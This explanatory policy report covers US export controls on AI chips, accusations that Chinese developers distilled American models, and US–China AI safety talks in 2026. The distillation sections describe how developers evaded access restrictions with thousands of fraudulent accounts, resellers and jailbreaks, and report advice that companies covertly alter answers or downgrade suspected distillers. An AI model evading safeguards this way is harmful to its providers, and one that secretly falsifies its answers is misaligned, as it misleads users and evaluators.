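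The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this practice. According to its text, the rule took effect on publication. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this was 19 November, though reports gave different dates. The rule is interim, so it already applies while BIS collects comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

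**Renting chips abroad.** A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to 758 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. BIS adds together sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

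A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still train a good 2025 model, but it could not compete in scale with the largest American training runs. A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The same cluster would need more than fifty years to train Grok 4.

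Companies can rent any amount of compute for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos or products for users, if the software does not generate new content and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A larger gap is that the rule covers exports, so its text does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Texas data centre, as the National Law Review points out.

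Operators of overseas data centres must find out who their customers are and who owns them, and be ready to pass the results to their chip suppliers. If an operator refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the duties continue after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence at that point.

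Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years, but it is not a fine for continuing to use the old ones.

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS judges the risk of diversion to China unacceptable in these countries. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

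Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports each month what it has sent and to whom. They are not exempt from the rule on renting, so an American cloud company may bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one if those chips will give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule. It is stricter in one respect, because the diffusion rule would have let companies export 26.9 million TPP to a customer each year without a licence.

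The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. BIS earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access. The bill has not passed (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now argues that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies to report past violations. Operators that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object, and a court may have to decide.

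### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.

American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for the Chinese government and Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports. Neither account mentions a charge or a court finding on either allegation. The rentals are not in dispute, but whether they were legal depends partly on BIS's contested reading of its 2023 rule.

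The affair also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, and that the decision lay with Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that he had received a classified warning in May. Trump defended Lutnick and suggested that he had wanted to avoid a rift with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. The rule may have been in preparation for some time, but the scandal made it hard for Commerce to hold it back.

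### China's countermeasures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of raw materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and electronics, and it imposed export controls on them during the 2025 trade conflict. It also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing later suspended that ban, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

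China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule as well. But Xi had reason to wait. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis told the newspaper that new rare-earth controls would destroy it. She thinks Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest restrictions, so they want to keep Trump on their side.

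China's slower response is to replace American chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because Chinese suppliers had already taken the market. Their market share doesn't show that their chips perform as well, since Beijing helped them by keeping their main competitor out. CNA reports that Chinese chips still cannot match everything the H200 does.

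Memory is a particular problem. As early as September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory, which BIS had restricted nine months earlier, as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. It argues for a policy, but continuing demand for Nvidia's chips supports its view that Huawei is behind, at least for now.

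Jensen Huang argued that the controls would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors by protecting them. The controls did give Chinese buyers a strong reason to try Huawei's chips. But when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Beijing limited imports to protect the same companies. By 2026, selling China better American chips probably could no longer stop its drive to make its own.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

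The prices Chinese companies pay are the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. CNA reports that by late October 2026 sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, worth more than $35 billion at list price, a sign that they did not have enough good chips.

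The prices also show that smuggling exists, since banned Blackwell servers were on sale, but smugglers have not brought in enough to end the shortage. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips, which are hard to smuggle and link together, so illegal supply probably helps smaller users more than the leading laboratories.

Beijing caused part of China's 2026 chip shortage by leaving 600,000 H200s in warehouses in Hong Kong. A company that connected these chips and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ training operations in less than four weeks. The American controls explain why Chinese companies had fewer chips in 2023 and 2024, but they explain much less of the shortage after January 2026.

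Scarce chips have had a smaller effect on the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which could mean either that the controls held China back or that they failed to stop it from following closely. Chinese developers also saved compute by building on others' methods and, according to American companies, by distillation. Even without controls, American companies would have had advantages, including earlier investment and more money.

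Any estimate of the controls' effect is a judgment, because no one can observe a China with free access to Nvidia's chips. The controls probably account for some months of the American lead. They have probably done more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because they limit what China can produce for itself.

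### Time, leverage and Chinese suspicion

Supporters argue that the controls give American companies more time for safety work. The controls matter to Dario Amodei's case for a slowdown because it depends on the American lead. If they extend that lead by a few months, American companies could use the time to test a model more thoroughly without falling behind China.

But someone has to decide to use the time this way, and the American government has not. Trump rejects a slowdown, and BIS justifies the rules by citing weapons, surveillance and cyber-espionage. The main danger it describes is China's use of advanced AI, rather than a failure to control the technology. In practice, companies have used the lead to build stronger models. The controls make a safety pause easier for a future government that wants one, but they do not make a pause more likely.

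The export controls also give Washington leverage, which it has used for purposes other than AI safety. The decision to sell the H200 followed trade negotiations and brought the Treasury a 25% fee. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries helped to secure rare earths. Neither concession required China to test a model or report an accident. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s also shows that a government that wants to be independent of American chips will not give up much for older ones. Access to Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment would be worth more to China, but it would reduce the American lead further, and Washington could not take the hardware back if China later broke its promise. Some proposals would instead use the chips themselves to check that both sides kept an agreement.

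Opponents of the controls fear that they lead Beijing to treat every American warning about AI safety as an attempt at containment. The objections to such restrictions in TC260's latest framework and in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative give this view some support. Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as meant to delay China's advanced AI. If that is right, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect the same aim behind an American proposal to limit large training runs.

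China has kept talking about AI safety despite the controls. It signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States issued the 2023 rules. On 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it their friendliest meeting of the year, although he expected no change in the underlying competition.

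The suspicion probably matters most when an agreement would affect China's progress. Chinese officials can support a hotline for AI accidents while opposing the chip rules, but a joint limit on training could preserve the American lead that the controls helped to create. American negotiators who wanted such a limit would probably have to offer to ease the controls somewhat, or at least agree to discuss chips.

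## Accusations of distillation and theft

Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train, but do not stop them from querying an American model and training on its answers, which is known as distillation. In 2026 American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models, but much weaker evidence that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. The dispute matters for safety diplomacy because a foreign evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities sends many of the same questions as a competitor trying to copy it.

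### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. A developer who has both models can train the weaker one, the "student", to produce the same probabilities as the stronger "teacher". The training reduces a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

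Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is then 0.89, and the lowest possible value is 0.80.

Customers of Claude or GPT normally see only the finished text, so they don't know p. They can still train the student to make the teacher's actual words more likely. For each word w* the teacher wrote, the loss is −ln q(w*). In the example, the loss is 0.69 when the teacher writes the first word, 1.20 for the second and 1.61 for the third. Over many samples the average is again 0.89, so customers train towards the same target as someone who can see the probabilities. But each sample contains much less information, so they need many more.

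In practice, outsiders collect answers only for the skills they want. Such a project can be small. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found their paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

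According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, is especially valuable for training, and American companies often hide the reasoning their models originally produce.

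The answers used in distillation reveal almost nothing about the teacher model's weights or network design, and the student's developer still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese developers had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not publish the length or cost of the exchanges, so any estimate of either needs assumptions. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens per exchange and that the developers paid $15 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models.

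| Developer | Exchanges (at least) | Estimated output | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion tokens | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion tokens | $390,000 |
| Total | 16.55 million | 33 billion tokens | about $500,000 |

If the average answer had 500 tokens, the total would be about 8 billion tokens and $124,000. With 10,000 tokens, it would be 166 billion tokens and $2.5 million. Programming tasks can also require a customer to send a lot of code with each question, and an average of 20,000 input tokens, at $3 per million, would add about $1 million. The cost was therefore probably between $100,000 and a few million dollars, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

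The data is also small compared with a model's main training data. 33 billion tokens is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. Distilled data of this size can't replace the main training, but it can be very useful afterwards, when a developer trains the base model to program, use tools or reason at length.

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts targeting one narrow skill. The developers bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

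### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February. It attributed the accounts involved to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using internet addresses, payment methods and the data attached to requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

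Anthropic's account is the best public evidence against particular companies, but Anthropic did not publish the logs that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress based on distillation should not count as proof that the controls have failed.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the companies' accusation on behalf of the US government. He wrote in a memo that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*, the only evidence he cited was "information" held by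 the government. A State Department cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also asked US diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Six days later, Kratsios posted that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

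The dates allow for some distillation but limit its role. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off between 12 and 30 June, so Moonshot would have had to collect data from it before then or in the two weeks before K3's release. That could be enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but it is far too short to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They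 also repeated the claim that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

The agencies list source models and skills for each company but give little that an outsider could check, and some of the details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Yet their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but their end date would still be too early.

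The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published as an open-weight model. The agencies also complain that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software. That broke Anthropic's regional restrictions, but it isn't distillation. These errors and additions are a reason not to rely on every line of the advisory, but they don't refute its main accusation, which matches Anthropic's data.

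Some evidence comes from a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which used jailbreaks to get models to reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, because a model can pick up another model's name from the many chatbot conversations on the internet. In July the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government had found "watermarks" from American models in many Chinese ones. A true watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, would be much stronger evidence if the government published it.

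### Broken terms, stolen secrets and espionage

American officials often call distillation theft, but the word covers acts that the law treats very differently.

Most of the alleged conduct is a breach of terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, and Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China. A company that breaks these terms can lose its account or face a lawsuit, though an American judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. False names and shared accounts make the breach worse, but distillation itself is legal. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

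In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the engineer, Linwei Ding, had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, an offence that requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so.

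Ding took internal Google documents, whereas a distiller collects answers that a company sells to the public, which are hard to call secret. Hidden chains of thought could more plausibly count as trade secrets, since companies try to conceal them. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a court might have to decide whether studying a product through a false account is theft. American officials seem to recognise the uncertainty. At talks in Chengdu in July, they warned their Chinese counterparts that "some" collection of outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, NDTV reports.

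State espionage requires a government to do or direct the spying, which the three agencies do not allege. They say Beijing "likely" knew what the companies were doing, which would mean a probability of between 55% and 80% if they use the word as American intelligence analysts normally do. But a government can know about such activity without having ordered it. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

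Press accounts have blurred these differences. Anthropic and the agencies describe customers with false accounts who used the models through ordinary interfaces and resellers, but Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities breaking into American networks to extract models. Nobody in these cases has accused the six companies of copying a model's weights, which would be far more serious because a thief with the weights could run the complete model.

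### China's replies

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander". The Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer after the accusation against Moonshot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the answer in translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The ministry said that the Americans had no evidence and no legal basis. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese model releases, and to Chinese models that already lead the world in some abilities. Both are reasonable objections to the idea that Chinese companies merely copy. For example, a distilled model that outperforms the original on a programming test has learned something from another source.

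Second, the ministry argued that Washington applies a double standard. It said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research, and that large American multinationals describe distillation as a common technique. The argument is stronger than American officials admit. American developers object when others learn from their models without permission, but they trained those models on books and web pages whose owners had not agreed to it, and in 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

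The ministry also called the threat of sanctions "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", meaning that Washington was using the charge to protect American dominance. The companies' terms give this view some support, because forbidding customers to build competing products protects the companies' market position as well as their property. The ministry added that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, so sanctions would also hurt American companies that want cheaper alternatives.

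The comparison with American companies has a weakness, because a company that distils an open-weight Chinese model usually does what the licence allows and doesn't need thousands of false accounts. Chinese developers would reply that they had no honest way to buy access to Claude. That explains why they used deception, but sellers are entitled to choose their customers.

CSET notes that the ministry flatly rejects the accusation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are consistent if the ministry denies only that Chinese companies *rely* on American models, which is close to the wording of its statement. Officials were more flexible in private. In Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, without committing to anything concrete.

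### How far does distillation explain China's progress?

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

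The agencies overstate the case when they say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data the company distilled. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost about $4,500. The company also used other American models, but it would have needed more than a thousand times as much data to double the published figure. The agencies have a better argument if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop the same abilities itself. That cost could be large, but nobody has published an estimate.

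Kimi K3 is the most important test case, because the accusation is specific and the model is very good. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes its efficiency to changes in the network's design. One is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, that needs less computation. Moonshot could not have learned these changes from Fable's answers. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just overtaken Fable 5 on Arena's programming leaderboard. But programming is also one of the skills that the agencies say Moonshot distilled, and a model can start by learning from another model's answers and then surpass it through practice.

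Kratsios himself wrote in April that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. He also expected distilled models to become less capable as American companies got better at detecting distillation, Axios reports. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers worried that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

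Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, above all programming, reasoning and tool use. It has helped much less with their base models, which need enormous amounts of other data and a lot of compute. If the gap between American and Chinese models widened after American companies blocked most distillation, that would be evidence that distillation had helped more than this. The gap seems to have widened in the autumn of 2026, but Chinese companies were also short of chips, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any limits on distillation.

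The security argument against distillation applies however much distillation has contributed to China's progress. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. This is plausible because some safeguards are filters separate from the model, and distillation does not copy them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese security agencies already use models from DeepSeek and others, and that better models would make Chinese cyberattacks faster and harder to detect. But Chinese developers can add their own safeguards to a distilled model, and a model trained without any American data could be just as dangerous. Better safeguards in Chinese models would therefore reduce the danger even if distillation continued.

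### What the dispute does to safety talks

In July American officials threatened the Chinese developers with investigations and sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" in response. Moonshot could lose customers and suppliers under sanctions, but they could not take K3 out of circulation. A draft export ban that Beijing published in October could also limit foreign use of China's leading language models. If both countries close their best models, each will know less about the other's, since American and British tests of Chinese models have relied mainly on public weights.

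The defences against distillation also get in the way of safety testing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack sends thousands of similar prompts, tries jailbreaks and asks for detailed reasoning. Anthropic has built tools to detect much the same behaviour. A Chinese institute that tested Claude this way in good faith would be hard to distinguish from a Chinese competitor.

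A Chinese institute testing American models might also get false results without knowing it. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise American companies to change their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, or to switch the user to a weaker model without notice. An evaluator could then conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. Companies could avoid this by giving recognised institutes special accounts, but they would have to trust a Chinese institute not to pass the answers on. That would be difficult because some members of China's network of safety institutes develop models themselves.

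The accusations have not stopped the two governments from talking. The Commerce Ministry's angry statement ended with a call for more dialogue on AI, and later in September, after the advisory, Washington and Beijing announced a new channel for such talks. A narrow agreement on distillation may even be possible. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. Both governments could condemn the use of false accounts without agreeing on whether distillation is theft. Washington would still have to decide whether to allow Chinese companies any legal access to American models, since China would otherwise get nothing in return for accepting a ban on false accounts.

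### Which safety knowledge can rivals share?

Distillation is one example of a broader worry that work on AI safety could help a rival build stronger AI. For instance, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful as products.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of a joint project. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information (such as weaknesses in a country's power grid), or give the rival a way to do harm (for example, by hiding a backdoor in shared software). They compare four areas of research and conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and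 shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The risk varies a great deal within each area.

| Area | Work with lower risk | Work with higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | a common definition of an AI incident, thresholds for unacceptable risk | detailed procedures for national security uses |
| Verification | methods to confirm facts that both sides already know, such as the compute used in training | work that reveals chip designs or data-centre security |
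| Infrastructure | open-source software for running tests | shared computing clusters, which a partner could misuse |
| Evaluations | tests for false or biased content | cyber tests, techniques that bring out a model's full ability, access to unreleased models |

Protocols are the least risky because their content is mostly common knowledge. They can still cause trouble, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour their own products. Evaluations are riskier because a good test can also serve as a training aid. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators need such techniques to measure the most a model can do, but developers can also use them to improve their products.

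Sharing a safety technique with an adversary has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues think that a reliable method to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission could be a modern equivalent. The comparison works only if developers can separate the method from the model, which is often difficult because many AI safeguards are part of the training.

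Newer work suggests that experts in both countries accept much of this analysis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) summarises a meeting in Singapore in May of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It says research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", outside sensitive intellectual property, and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its examples include risk thresholds, incident reporting and some forms of verification. The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The American agencies named Alibaba in their advisory less than four months after the meeting.

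The Singapore group had an easier task than governments do, because it only had to agree on what researchers should study, which commits no company to hand over anything. Some of its priorities would still be difficult to pursue jointly. The group wants chains of thought to remain accurate and readable so that people can monitor them for signs of deception. American and Chinese researchers could publish methods for this, but they could hardly exchange the chains of thought of their best closed models, which are among the things American companies most want to keep from distillers. Shared tests for biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a detailed list of the knowledge a model must not have would also help someone build a weapon.

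Open-weight models offer a partial way around this. Researchers in both countries can download the same model, try to remove its safeguards, and compare results without querying a competitor's servers. Bengio and colleagues also call the misuse of open-weight models a shared international problem. Joint work on these models would reveal few secrets, but it would miss dangers that appear first in the strongest closed models. For those dangers, the two governments would have to rely on agreed ways to report what they find.

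## US–China government talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without any agreement. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, through which they can warn or question each other about a serious AI event, but they have not published any rules for it. They have also reached two understandings about weapons. The White House published the one on nuclear weapons in 2024. The one on military decisions, reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, is known mainly from a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

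### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. The presidents authorised talks between their governments, and officials met on 14 May 2024.

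The delegations were badly matched. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The agencies that write Chinese AI policy, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, played only a supporting role. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, as it had with earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risks.

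Four people who attended said the Americans had high hopes for the meeting but quickly lost them, because the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. Each delegation also raised complaints that the other could not settle in Geneva. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the controls on AI chips. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing global rules, which the Americans would not endorse. The American election was less than six months away, so Chinese officials also had a reason to wait for the next president.

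The Americans publicly called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the two governments issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

A different Chinese delegation might have made some difference, though the dispute over chips would have remained. Four months after the Geneva talks, TC260 published the first version of its safety framework, which covered loss of control. Some Chinese officials were therefore probably already working on the subject when the diplomats in Geneva called it academic.

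After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the person deciding. Neither side can check that the other complies, but no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine make this decision.

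### Beijing, May 2026

The second Trump administration was lukewarm about resuming the talks until Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to a few partners in April 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Chinese officials at first treated the model's hacking abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for cutting off Chinese customers. Then they began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms networks and infrastructure remained exposed, which gave China good reason to want a crisis line.

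Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published its own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May, but Geopolitechs noted after Guo's briefing that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue.

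American officials confirmed the plan only in interviews, and in somewhat different tones. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. That goal suits both governments because it restrains terrorists and criminals without requiring either country to slow down.

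### New York and Washington, September 2026

By early September the Americans had planned to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks by AI, and had raised the idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). They also planned to complain about distillation. Chinese officials stressed the importance of the talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained that Beijing had not published its own agenda and so left Washington to shape the discussion (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

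Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Most of the meeting was about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI besides the headline. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry later called it the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. Some accounts shorten this to the first AI dialogue, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

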